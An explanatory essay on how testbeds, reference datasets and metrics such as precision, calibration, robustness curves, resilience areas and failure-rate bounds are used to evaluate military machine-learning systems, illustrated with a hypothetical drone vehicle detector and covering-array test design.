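# Testbeds and Reference Datasets for Measuring the Robustness, Resilience and Safety of Military AI

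## What military AI testing has to find out

Military AI testing generates data about how an AI system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation judges those data against stated criteria. An armed force does both so that it knows what it is buying and fielding. Testers mainly use testbeds and reference datasets. A testbed is a controlled, instrumented and repeatable environment for trying out a system, such as software, a simulator or a physical range. A reference dataset is a shared, documented set of test data on which testers score competing systems in the same way. Most public information about this work comes from the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

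In a hypothetical but typical purchase, an army wants software that finds military vehicles in images from its drones. Several vendors offer a model, and each reports high accuracy on its own pictures. The buyer needs to know which model it can trust at night, in blowing dust, and against an enemy who drapes nets over vehicles and parks them under trees. Because each vendor chose its own pictures, perhaps most of them from clear days, the scores are not comparable and may not cover the conditions the buyer cares about.

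### How a model learns

A conventional program follows rules that its programmers wrote. Some AI works the same way and poses no new problem for testers. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written by the Pentagon's developmental test office for government test teams, treats rule-based AI as ordinary software and concentrates on machine learning.

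In machine learning, developers collect examples and use a training program to find the rules for recognising a tank, or something that works like rules, rather than writing the rules themselves. For the vehicle finder, people label each vehicle in thousands of drone images and draw a box round it. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. The training program runs the model on an image, compares the output with the human labels, computes a penalty for the errors and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. It repeats this until the penalty stops falling.

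The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational tests of AI. It mainly covers supervised learning, or learning from labelled examples, and leaves out generative AI until test procedures for it mature. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what is required, while guidebooks explain how to do it.

Developers do not train on everything they have. They commonly set aside 10 to 30 percent of the data as a test set and use the rest for training and validation. The parameters adjust to the training set. The validation set is for checks along the way, when developers choose settings such as the number of layers in the network and watch for the point at which further training stops helping. Often the data swap roles: developers cut them into, say, five parts, train on four, check on the fifth, and repeat until each part has had its turn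 as the check. Only when these choices are final do they run the model on the test set. (Confusingly, the Pentagon also uses "validation" for a judgement about whether data or a simulation suit their intended purpose.)

The split guards against overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training examples as if they were patterns. If most of the tanks in one vendor's collection stand on gravel, for example, gravel may raise the model's score for "tank". A test set from the same collection will expose a model that has merely memorised individual pictures, but not one that relies on gravel, because the tanks in the test pictures mostly stand on gravel too. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires a further, independent test set that shares no items with the others, that developers never see, and that includes conditions absent from the training data. For the drone buyer,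 that means pictures of netted vehicles at night that no vendor has had.

### Why the code does not reveal the behaviour

Training produces a file of numbers, called parameters, and a fairly short program does arithmetic with them. An engineer can read the program to learn how the arithmetic works, but not whether the model will find a tank under a camouflage net. In conventional software, an inspector could look for the lines that handle low light and check them. A trained model's handling of low light is instead spread across its parameters, which can number in the hundreds of millions in a computer-vision model and generally do not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

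Knowing how a model was trained does not help much either. Two training runs on the same data can produce two different models, as the Department of Defense manual warns, and nobody can generally predict how much retraining on new data will change performance. Researchers have built tools that partly help. A saliency map, for instance, shows which parts of an image the output depends on most, which might reveal that the model relies on the gravel. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends such tools as a source of evidence. Testers still have to run the model to find out where it will work and where it will fail, because, as the guidebook concedes, theory does not yet offer a practical way to determine this.

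### The model and the system around it

Soldiers use AI models as part of larger systems. The Pentagon distinguishes the AI model, a component that turns inputs into outputs, from the AI-enabled system, which operates wholly or partly by means of AI. In the vehicle example, the system includes the drone, its camera, the onboard computer, the radio link, the screen and the operator. Any of these can make the system perform poorly even when the model is good. A vendor may have to compress the model to fit the drone's small computer, and the Department of Defense manual tells testers to consider how compression affects it. An operator who gets forty false alarms an hour may stop looking at the screen.

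A well-designed system can also make up for a weak model. In a design called runtime assurance, a monitor runs beside the model. When an input looks unlike anything in the training data, the monitor switches to a less capable but more dependable alternative, which may be a human operator. This makes the system more complicated to test. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, testers must establish that the monitor detects trouble in real time, that the system can switch to the fallback and back again, and that the fallback can do the job. A model's score is therefore only indirect evidence about the system, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

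### Developmental and operational testing

Armed forces traditionally test in two stages. During design and development, engineers use developmental testing to find faults and check that the product meets its technical requirements. Operational testing comes when the system is nearly finished, and checks whether representative users can carry out the mission with it in realistic conditions. A developmental test of the vehicle finder might run the model over ten thousand labelled images and count the misses by time of day and weather. An operational test would have an ordinary reconnaissance platoon use the drone at night to look for vehicles that another unit was hiding.

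The US Air Force has kept developmental and operational testing separate for aircraft. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter by a scientific committee advising the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the sequence. A system must pass developmental testing before it moves on to operational testing, and must pass that before it is cleared for fielding. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing.

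This works as long as the design stays the same between stages. AI models seldom do, because developers retrain them as conditions change, and each retraining in effect produces a new item to test. The committee was certain that fielded models would encounter conditions absent from their training data. Under the Department of Defense manual, operational testing therefore continues while a system is in service.

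### Robustness, resilience and safety

Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions differ from those expected, whether the difference is natural or caused by an adversary. Resilience is how well a system keeps working during a disruption and how quickly it recovers. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property or friendly forces, and testers measure it by the rate and severity of hazardous events.

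A system can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose a vehicle finder detects tanks as reliably in fog as in sunshine, but its software hangs when the drone loses its data link and stays hung after the link returns. It is robust to fog but not resilient. A competing product that resumes within seconds of every lost link but misses most vehicles after sunset is resilient without being robust to darkness. A third product might perform steadily in all weathers and recover from every interruption, yet always mark ambulances as armoured carriers. If crews fire based on its output, it may well be the most dangerous of the three.

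Official documents define "robustness" in different ways. The Department of Defense guidebook records two technical uses: insensitivity to small changes in the input, and acceptable worst-case performance. A model can have the first property without the second. One that reports "no vehicle" for every image is unaffected by any change in the input, but its worst-case performance is terrible. For a whole system, the guidebook defines robustness as avoiding unacceptable performance across the entire mission. The checklist in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's responsible-AI toolkit, extends the term to cover human error, malicious use and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from).

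"Resilience" is even less clearly defined. The guidebook's glossary has an entry for robustness but not for resilience. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes building resilience against deceptive inputs, which the Pentagon's other documents would mostly classify as robustness.

The disagreement about safety is over what counts as harm. Kapusta and colleagues use definitions from MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system-safety standard. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, a mishap is an event that results in harm, and risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. They count damage to mission outcomes as harm, so a missed tank can be a safety matter. The Department of Defense manual briefly explains system safety with examples of harm to users, equipment and other systems, which suggests that a missed tank is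 a performance failure.

Disagreement over these terms can leave dangers untested. Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom work in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, describe a robot that passes both a security and a safety review. The security team checks it for familiar software flaws and the safety board checks its mechanical reliability, but neither examines whether a doctored input could cause a dangerous manoeuvre. A buyer who asks vendors for a "robust, resilient and safe" product without defining those terms risks the same result.

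### Why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible

Even comprehensive weapons testing covers only a sample of the possible cases. Aircraft testers, for example, define the envelope of altitudes, speeds and weather in which the aircraft will fly, take measurements at selected points and infer how it behaves between them. This works because the aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly across most of the envelope, and engineers know from physics where it does not, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense concludes in its guidebook that this approach is no longer feasible for many AI components, and gives five reasons.

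- Outputs are unpredictable in practice. Errors need not follow a regular statistical distribution or grow gradually towards the edge of the envelope, so a vehicle finder might do well from 500 metres and from 1,000 and fail at 700.
- Small changes in the input can alter the output sharply, including changes too slight for a person to notice. This undermines repetition as well. A tester who flies the same route at the same hour the next day cannot reproduce yesterday's image pixel for pixel, and may get a different result from what looks like the same test.
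- Some models are complex and opaque. If testers cannot trace why a model found the tank, they cannot rule out that it was responding to the gravel, and a run of successes may be luck.
- Parameter spaces have many dimensions. The guidebook applies "parameter" both to the learned values inside a model and to the conditions of a mission, and the difficulty arises with both. Ten operating conditions with only three settings each already give 59,049 combinations.
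- Behaviour depends in complex ways on the training data. What a model does at dusk depends on which dusk images it learned from, how people labelled them and what else was in the frame. If the test images are as unrepresentative as the training images, a poor model can look like a good one.

The reasons overlap. Opacity and the number of learned values are nearly the same problem, and unpredictability largely results from the others. The argument depends mostly on testers being unable to interpolate between results. No theory predicts where a model's behavior will change abruptly, as an aircraft's does near the speed of sound, so good results at two points don't show that the model works between them. Fast development adds to the difficulty because a result may describe a version that is no longer in use. However, the conclusion covers only "many" AI components, and testers can still map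 some simple ones thoroughly.

The Department of Defense guidebook advises measuring average and worst-case performance separately, rather than with a single planned grid of trials. A grid may still work for the average. For the worst case, testers deliberately search for failures, using each result to choose the next trial. Mathematical proofs can sometimes put limits on a model's errors, but researchers have had trouble extending them to large networks.

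### The Air Force's position in 2023

In 2023 at least one large test organisation, the US Air Force, was not ready to do all this. A National Academies committee had spent more than a year studying the question at the Air Force's request. Its report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), found that the service had no service-wide policies or infrastructure for testing AI-enabled autonomous systems and relied largely on ad hoc procedures. It also found no standard, repeatable process for acquiring, integrating and sustaining AI. The Air Force had these gaps despite seven decades of organised flight testing and a test wing that alone flew more than 7,400 missions a year. According to Federal News Network, a news outlet covering the US government, the report found that the Air Force could not test AI with nearly the rigour it had long demanded of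 its other weapons.

May Casterline, the committee's co-chair and a data scientist at the chip company Nvidia, told Federal News Network that the problem was the timing of tests. The existing infrastructure was used to test physical weapons at fixed milestones before fielding, but AI needs to be retrained on data from the field and tested again as it changes.

The committee had little evidence to judge. It noted that the lack of formal guidance had made the Air Force's methods hard to assess, and that the projects it reviewed had mostly followed sound commercial practice. Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to pick out objects in drone footage, is the nearest real counterpart to the vehicle finder. According to the National Academies, it was added to an Air Force intelligence system after fielding, outside the usual acquisition process.

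The Pentagon has since filled much of the gap in guidance with its operational-test manual of December 2024 and guidebook of February 2025. In September 2025, the Department of Defense (2025) added a companion guidebook on autonomous systems. Infrastructure takes longer and costs more to provide, and the National Academies committee had warned that leaders commonly underestimate the time, expert staff and money such modernisation takes.

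## Turning robustness, resilience and safety into numbers

The Pentagon has published many questions for testers but few formulas. The Tradewind AI checklist, for example, covers whether a team has tested its system against natural disturbances, deliberate attacks and drifting data, but it gives no units or passing marks. An army comparing two vehicle-detection systems therefore has to choose its own measures. Most of the usable ones start with an ordinary score for correctness and track how it changes as conditions get worse.

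### Correctness and stated confidence

Suppose testers cut a set of drone images into 1,000 patches, 60 of which contain a vehicle. Model A marks 90 patches as containing a vehicle, and 54 of them do. Model B marks 40, and 36 of them do.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles missed | 6 | 24 |
| False alarms | 36 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.60 |
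| F1 score | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct. It suits this task badly because vehicles are rare, so a model that never marked anything would score 94 percent. The Department of Defense guidebook gives a more extreme example, a terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack" and is 99.99999 percent accurate. Precision is the share of marks that are correct. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the model finds. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and here it is the same for both models.

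Most users would prefer one to the other. A reconnaissance platoon that can take a second look at every mark might well prefer A, while a crew choosing targets would worry about the 36 false alarms. The guidebook advises asking users which error is worse, then checking that the developer trained the model with the same preference. A developer can usually reduce one error while increasing the other by moving the threshold at which the model reports a vehicle, so a single pair of precision and recall figures describes the model at only one threshold.

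Precision also depends on how common vehicles are. If only 6 patches in 1,000 held a vehicle, and model A kept the same recall and the same rate of false alarms on empty ground, its precision would fall from 0.60 to about 0.12. High precision reported by a vendor on a collection full of vehicles is therefore weak evidence of how precise the model would be in a search of mostly empty desert.

Many models also attach a confidence to each output, such as "vehicle, 90 percent". Calibration is how well those figures match the share of outputs that are right. To measure it, testers group outputs by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model makes 200 detections at 90 percent confidence, of which 140 are right, and 100 at 60 percent, of which 60 are right. The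 gaps are 0.20 and zero, so the calibration error is (200 × 0.20 + 100 × 0) / 300, or about 0.13. An operator who checked only the low-confidence detections would miss 60 of the 100 errors.

A well-calibrated model can still be useless. A model that assigned a 6 percent chance of a vehicle to every patch in the first test would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish patches with vehicles from those without. Calibration can also vary with conditions, so a figure measured on daylight images may not hold at night.

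All of these numbers describe the model alone. CDAO (2024), the Pentagon's AI office, announced four testing frameworks in May 2024, and only one covers models. The others cover how people and the system work together, the integration of the system's parts, and operational testing. Even for the model alone, correctness on a fixed set of images is only a starting point, because it doesn't measure how well the model performs when the images get worse.

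### Robustness as performance retained

Let P be whichever score the buyer cares about, and let s be the severity of a disturbance, such as the density of dust. P(0) is the score without the disturbance. Robustness at severity s is then the share of performance that the model retains:

robustness(s) = P(s) / P(0)

A detector with a recall of 0.90 in clear air and 0.45 in thick dust has a robustness of 0.5 at that severity, the ratio of the two recalls. Plotting this ratio for several severities produces a robustness curve, which shows whether performance declines gradually or drops sharply at some point. A buyer can also read off the severity at which the model falls below the mission's minimum.

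The ratio can mislead on its own. A model with a recall of 0.30 in every condition has a perfect robustness of 1.0, but in thick dust it finds fewer vehicles than the model that lost half its performance. Testers should report P(0) next to the curve.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre, recommended such curves to defence evaluators in 2021. Its researchers had seen defence teams neglect practices already standard in machine learning, and warned that scoring mainly on a known test set could favour a model that had memorised it. They recommended using large, varied test sets kept strictly separate from training data, and testing models on slightly altered inputs and on data from new sensors, threats or environments. They also wanted evaluators to report average and worst-case results.

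Average and worst-case performance can differ widely. Suppose a model gets all 100 clean images in a test set right. Testers then make 20 slightly altered versions of each image, all at the same severity, and the model gets 1,800 of the 2,000 right. Its average performance is 0.90. For worst-case performance, testers count an image as a success only if the model gets every version right. If the 200 errors all fall on ten images, worst-case performance is also 0.90. If they fall evenly, two to an image, it is zero. Even the worst-case figure may overstate the model's robustness, because an adversary could try more than 20 versions and find errors that the testers missed.

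Researchers disagree about whether the average or the worst case matters more. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), written partly by scientists from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, favours measuring the probability of error among slightly altered inputs over checking whether any error exists. It argues that every application tolerates some risk, and that almost no model could withstand every possible alteration of every input. This is persuasive for dust and sensor noise, which are not designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. It is much less persuasive for camouflage, because an enemy needs only one pattern that works. A military buyer therefore needs the average for dust and sensor noise, and the worst case for deliberate attacks.

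Better worst-case performance often means worse average performance. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that developers can make this trade-off by changing the penalty used in training to reduce the worst errors. A vendor who did so may look mediocre in a contest on clean images.

Testers also need a way to measure severity. They can measure a rotation by its angle, and they commonly measure altered pixels by the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A new sensor or an unfamiliar type of tank has no such natural scale. Testers can use a statistical distance between the old and new data, or ask experts to rank the changes, but two laboratories that rank them differently will draw different curves for the same model.

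International standards have not settled how to measure robustness. According to *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the ISO/IEC 24029 documents set out a workflow for assessing the robustness of neural networks and sort the properties to assess into stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. Some of the proposed robustness metrics the survey lists actually measure correctness. The Matthews correlation coefficient, for instance, combines hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections into one number. It measures robustness only when testers compute it at several severities of disturbance.

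### Resilience as area under a curve

Resilience concerns time. Testers record performance P(t) throughout a mission of length T, disrupt the system partway through, and compare the area under the resulting curve with the area that undisturbed performance P₀ would have given:

resilience = ∫ P(t) dt / (P₀ × T), with the integral running from 0 to T

In a hypothetical 60-minute mission, performance is normally 0.90. Jamming cuts it to 0.45 for 10 minutes, after which it recovers linearly over 20 minutes. Without jamming, the area under the performance curve would be 0.90 × 60 = 54. The 10 minutes at 0.45 reduce that area by 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, and the recovery period reduces it by another ½ × 0.45 × 20 = 4.5. The remaining area is 45, and 45 / 54 is about 0.83 of the undisturbed area.

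Very different missions can have the same score. A system that failed completely for 10 minutes and then recovered instantly would also lose 9 units and score 0.83, as would one that dropped to 0.75 at the start and never recovered. *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience* (2023) criticizes area measures in general for revealing little about the underlying processes. The score also depends on the length of the mission, so the same jamming in a two-hour mission would give about 0.92. A useful report therefore includes the depth of the drop, the time to recover and the length of the mission.

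The meaning of the area depends on what P(t) measures. *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience* (2023) defines functionality as the rate at which a system accomplishes its mission, so the area is the total amount accomplished. A score of 0.83 then means that the drone did five-sixths of its normal work. If testers use recall instead, the score has this meaning only when vehicles appear at a steady rate. If an enemy column crosses during the 10 bad minutes, the mission could fail even though the score is still 0.83.

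*How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (Ligo, Kott and Linkov, 2021), a paper from US Army researchers, describes an earlier simulation in which a cyberattack halved a military system's performance but barely affected the mission, measured by such things as the number of flights flown. A curve tracking only technical performance would have exaggerated the damage. The researchers concede that mission accomplishment is even harder to measure than technical performance, because the links between the two are often indirect. A mission may also need one function in its first half and a different one in its second, so the importance of each changes over time.

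They object to the area mainly because it mixes the resilience of the system with the strength of the attack. The same system scores lower when the attack lasts longer. They suggest plotting performance against the adversary's cumulative effort instead of time. This would allow comparisons at equal effort, but it requires a unit of effort, and the measure has no meaning when there is no attack.

A simpler remedy is to subject every competing system to the same scripted disruption. *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It* (2021) compares this to materials testing, in which engineers apply a known load to a sample, vary the load and record the response. The scores can rank systems under the disruption tested, but they do not show how the systems would fare under a more severe one.

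When a mission has several objectives, their resilience scores must be combined. *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (2023) uses the root mean square, which squares the scores, averages them and takes the square root. Squaring gives higher scores more weight, so a system that scores 1.0 on one objective and 0.2 on another gets 0.72, compared with a plain average of 0.60. If every objective is essential, the weakest result should count most, so the lowest score is a safer summary.

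### Safety and the clean test record

Safety testers look for events they hope never to see, so they often have to draw conclusions from a record with no failures in it. Let p be the probability of a hazardous event in one trial. If trials are independent, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers then look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

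(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to −ln(0.05) / n, which is about 3 / n. Running 300 trials without a failure therefore bounds the failure rate at about 1 in 100, and showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7 / n, and testers need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

Statisticians call this 95 percent confidence, which is unrelated to the confidence a model attaches to its outputs. It means that a system with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would produce such a clean record at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that the system has a 95 percent chance of meeting the target, because that chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

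Stricter targets quickly increase the number of tests required. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses the example of the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, where one target was a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands. Showing that with 99 percent confidence takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests. By comparison, military targets can be looser than they look. If a crew relies on 200 outputs in a mission, a rate of one hazardous error per 1,000 outputs means an 18 percent chance of at least one during the mission.

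A bound on the rate also leaves out severity. Marking an ambulance as an armoured carrier and marking a rock as a lorry are both false alarms, but they may have very different consequences. Testers need a separate count and bound for each class of harm.

These calculations assume that trials are independent, but frames of drone footage seldom are. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, perhaps all of the same tank in the same light. If the model recognises the tank in the first frame, it will probably recognise it in the rest, so the tester learns little more from 3,000 frames than from one.

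Salako and Zhao calculate the effect with a model whose two parameters are the overall failure rate and the probability that one failure directly follows another. If trials are independent, a system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 in a row. In their model, that chance rises to 22 percent if half of all failures are directly followed by another, and to 74 percent if nine in ten are. In the last case, a tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to have as much confidence as 3,000 independent ones would give. If every failure is followed by another, the system has a 99.9 percent chance of passing a test of any length.

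They also consider a sceptical assessor who thinks the trials are probably independent but allows a 5 percent chance that successes and failures cluster. As clean trials accumulate, the assessor's guaranteed minimum confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. This happens because a very long clean record could come from a reliable system, or from a bad one if the trials were too easy or the scoring missed its failures. Past a certain point, more of the same trials cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A related paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that a spotless record can even give less confidence than one with some failures, though in other cases assuming independence makes hardly any difference.

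Testers of a vehicle finder should count separate encounters, on different days and over different ground, rather than frames. They should also check that their scoring would detect a failure. After retraining the model, they may have to start the count again.

### How many images a test needs

Estimating an ordinary accuracy takes far fewer trials than bounding a rare hazard. For an accuracy a and a margin of error E, the usual formula at 95 percent confidence is:

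n = 1.96² × a × (1 − a) / E²

If the expected accuracy is 90 percent and the margin of error is 3 percentage points, the required sample size n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 images. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of images needed.

The 384 images give a single accuracy figure for the whole test set. If they are spread over ten conditions, each has about 38, and the margin within a condition grows to more than 9 points. A buyer who wants the 3-point margin in each of the ten needs ten times as many images, about 3,840. Hard conditions can require even more. Where accuracy is only 60 percent, the formula gives about 1,024 images. Ten factors with three settings each produce 59,049 combinations, which would require more than 22 million images. Nobody can test them all this way, so testers have to choose which to sample.

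Clustering is a problem here too, because it widens the margin of error. If the 384 images are really 48 sightings with eight frames each, and frames of the same sighting have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction divides the sample by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.5 = 4.5. That leaves the equivalent of 85 independent images and a margin of about 6 points instead of 3.

### Weighting scores to the mission

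A test set rarely contains conditions in the proportions that a mission will. Testers can correct for this if they have kept the score for each condition separate. They multiply each score by the share of the mission expected in that condition and add up the results:

mission score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₖPₖ, where the weights w add up to 1

Suppose model C has an accuracy of 96 percent by day and 70 percent at night, and model D has 90 and 84 percent.

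| Share of the mission by day | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90.8% | 88.8% |
| 70% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| 40% | 80.4% | 86.4% |

C is better for a force that flies mostly by day, and D for one that flies mostly at night. The ranking flips at 70 percent daylight. A contest that published only an overall score would in effect have made the choice through its mix of images, possibly without anyone noticing. (Near the crossing point the gap is also small enough to be sampling error, which matters when buyers compare vendors.)

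Dong and colleagues apply the same principle on a much finer scale. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often inputs will fall in each cell during use, multiply that by the model's estimated error rate in the cell, and add up the results. In one demonstration on artificial two-dimensional data divided into 62,500 cells, the unweighted average error was 0.30 percent. Weighting by expected use raised it to 0.49 percent, because the model made most of its errors near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs were also most common.

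The method is harder to use on images because the number of cells becomes extremely large, so Dong and colleagues compress the images into a smaller set of features and sample some of the cells. They also assume that the available data reflect real use, but admit that this is often untrue because developers tend to collect balanced data so that the model learns every category.

War adds a difficulty because the enemy can influence the weights. An opponent who learns that model C is weak at night will move at night, and the 80 percent daylight in the plan may become 40. A buyer can prepare for that by calculating the score for several plausible mixes of conditions and looking closely at the worst condition. A buyer who keeps the scores for each condition can calculate the score for a new mix without running new trials.

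### One score for trustworthiness

A buyer may now have dozens of numbers for each product, and some researchers have tried to combine such evidence under the heading of trustworthiness. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) of MITRE, a non-profit that runs federal research centres, propose a metric for the Pentagon's developmental testers. The metric is based on checklists about how a team developed its system. The requirements checklist has 14 items, including whether end users took part and whether the team specified a way to swap out the model for retraining.

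The answers shape the test plan. If the developers have defined the hardware's limits, testers go up to those limits; if not, they test the hardware until it fails. This seems a sensible way to decide what to test, but the answers record development choices rather than performance. A team could meet every item and still deliver a finder that fails in dust. Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to validate their recommendations through pilots.

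Any single score can hide trade-offs. A product that scored 0.95 for robustness, 0.95 for resilience and 0.50 for safety would have the same average, 0.80, as one that scored 0.80 for all three. A commander who saw only the average would not know that the first product had a serious safety problem, and a vendor could make up for a low safety score by improving robustness or resilience. The average also depends on how the scores are weighted, which is a judgement about what matters, even though the result looks like a measurement. *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024), a study for the Pentagon by the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, lists balancing results from tasks with possibly competing objectives among the subjects that need further work.

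The counterargument is that decision-makers need a summary. A purchasing board has to choose one product, and its members cannot remember forty figures for each of six vendors. If testers refuse to summarise the results, the members will do it themselves, perhaps by relying on whichever number they understand best. With an official summary, others can at least inspect and dispute the weights.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes a "measurement tree" with the data at the bottom and a single value at the top. Each level above the data summarises the one below it by a stated rule. A board can read the top value, then trace it down to the safety score and from there to the trials.

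The tree makes the influence of the rules easy to see. One of their examples has four data points, 1, 3, 2 and 2, in two pairs. If each level takes the average, the top value is 2, and if each takes the maximum, it is 3. Regrouping the same four points also changes the result. With the 1 in a group by itself and the other three together, averaging gives about 1.7.

Greenberg and colleagues rank one tree above another only when both have the same structure and rules and the first is at least as good at every point. Their method does not rank the two products with an average of 0.80, because each is better than the other somewhere in the tree. This answers the objection about hidden trade-offs, but the board still has to make the hard choice between the products.

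Minimum standards can make that choice easier. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that some levels of precision or recall are unacceptable, and the same must be true of some rates of hazardous error. A board could first reject any product that falls below a fixed minimum on any attribute, then use the summary only to rank the rest. A safety minimum of 0.70 would exclude the first product, whatever its average. The ranking would still need margins of error, and Greenberg and colleagues caution that their trees do not yet handle uncertainty well enough to compare models directly.

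## How a test dataset is built

A model's score applies only to the conditions in the test images. If testers photograph 4,000 tanks in sunshine, they can measure recall in sunshine very precisely but will learn almost nothing about recall at dusk. Test teams therefore plan a dataset's contents before they collect it. Forgetting a condition can be expensive, because the team may have to bring back the drones, vehicles and crews to add it.

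### Intended use and operating conditions

The team starts by writing down what the model is for. The vehicle finder's purpose might be to help a reconnaissance platoon find military vehicles from a small drone, by day and night, with an operator checking every mark. Each part of this purpose affects which pictures the dataset needs. Because false alarms will use up the operator's time, the team needs plenty of pictures of empty ground. If a gun crew acted on the marks directly, the team would also need many more pictures of ambulances and civilian lorries.

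Developers don't always want to set such limits. Lanus and Freeman (2025) note in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that the requirements for an AI model are often implicit in its training data, and that developers gather a lot of data, hoping to cover every condition. Testers cannot check a dataset against every condition, so they have to set the limits themselves.

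Next, the team lists the operating conditions that might affect performance. Testers call each condition a factor and divide it into levels. The levels for light might be day, dusk and night. Distance is continuous, so the team has to pick either values, such as 500, 1,000 and 2,000 metres, or bands.

Experts can suggest which factors matter, and experiments can check their suggestions. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes such an experiment using RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images of aircraft. Researchers trained 31 object detectors of the same design, leaving one level of one factor, such as a season, out of each training set. They kept the training sets the same size and compared performance on test images with and without the missing level. Image resolution, type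 of landscape and hour of day all affected precision, recall and F1, while season affected only recall. A dummy factor with random values had no significant effect, as expected. According to Lanus and Freeman, the camera's angle from the vertical had no significant effect either.

A test team could use such results to stop varying the camera angle and spend the money on collecting data at more hours of the day. However, the method needs a new model for every exclusion, and the number of models becomes unmanageable when researchers study combinations of factors. The results may also not carry over from satellites to drones.

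The list of factors will probably omit something. DataEval's *Coverage*, part of the documentation for an image dataset analysis tool, gives the example of a dataset with many images of cows but only one or two of cows on beaches. If nobody recorded the background, checking the recorded factors will not reveal this gap. The tool instead finds images that have too few similar images in the dataset, and a person then works out what they have in common.

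### Which combinations to cover

If the team chooses six factors with three levels each, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, more than most teams could stage. But many failures may depend on only two factors at once, such as a net at dusk. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, for a total of 135. The twelve cases below include all 135 of these two-factor combinations.

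| Case | Light | Air | Ground | Distance | Vehicle | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Open | 500 m | Tank | None |
| 2 | Dusk | Rain | Wooded | 1,000 m | Carrier | Branches |
| 3 | Night | Dust | Built-up | 2,000 m | Lorry | Net |
| 4 | Day | Clear | Wooded | 1,000 m | Lorry | Net |
| 5 | Dusk | Clear | Open | 2,000 m | Carrier | Net |
| 6 | Day | Rain | Open | 2,000 m | Lorry | Branches |
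| 7 | Dusk | Rain | Built-up | 500 m | Lorry | None |
| 8 | Night | Rain | Wooded | 500 m | Tank | Net |
| 9 | Dusk | Dust | Wooded | 2,000 m | Tank | None |
| 10 | Night | Dust | Open | 1,000 m | Carrier | None |
| 11 | Day | Dust | Built-up | 500 m | Carrier | Branches |
| 12 | Night | Clear | Built-up | 1,000 m | Tank | Branches |

Mathematicians call such a table a covering array. Each case contains 15 pairs, so nine cases would be enough if no pair appeared twice. With six factors, however, some repetition is unavoidable, and *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 12 as the smallest possible number of cases. The reduction in test cases grows with the number of factors. Ten factors with three levels have 59,049 combinations, but 14 cases can cover every pair.

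Real lists also contain impossible combinations. If the team added movement as a factor, it would have to rule out a vehicle driving under a fixed net, then rearrange the cases so that every possible pair still appeared.

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that depend on three or more factors. The six factors have 540 three-way combinations of levels, and the twelve cases contain only 240. For example, no case has a netted vehicle on a clear night, although case 12 has a clear night, case 4 has a net in clear air and case 8 has a net at night. An enemy hiding from drones might well keep its vehicles under nets every clear night, so this gap could matter a lot.

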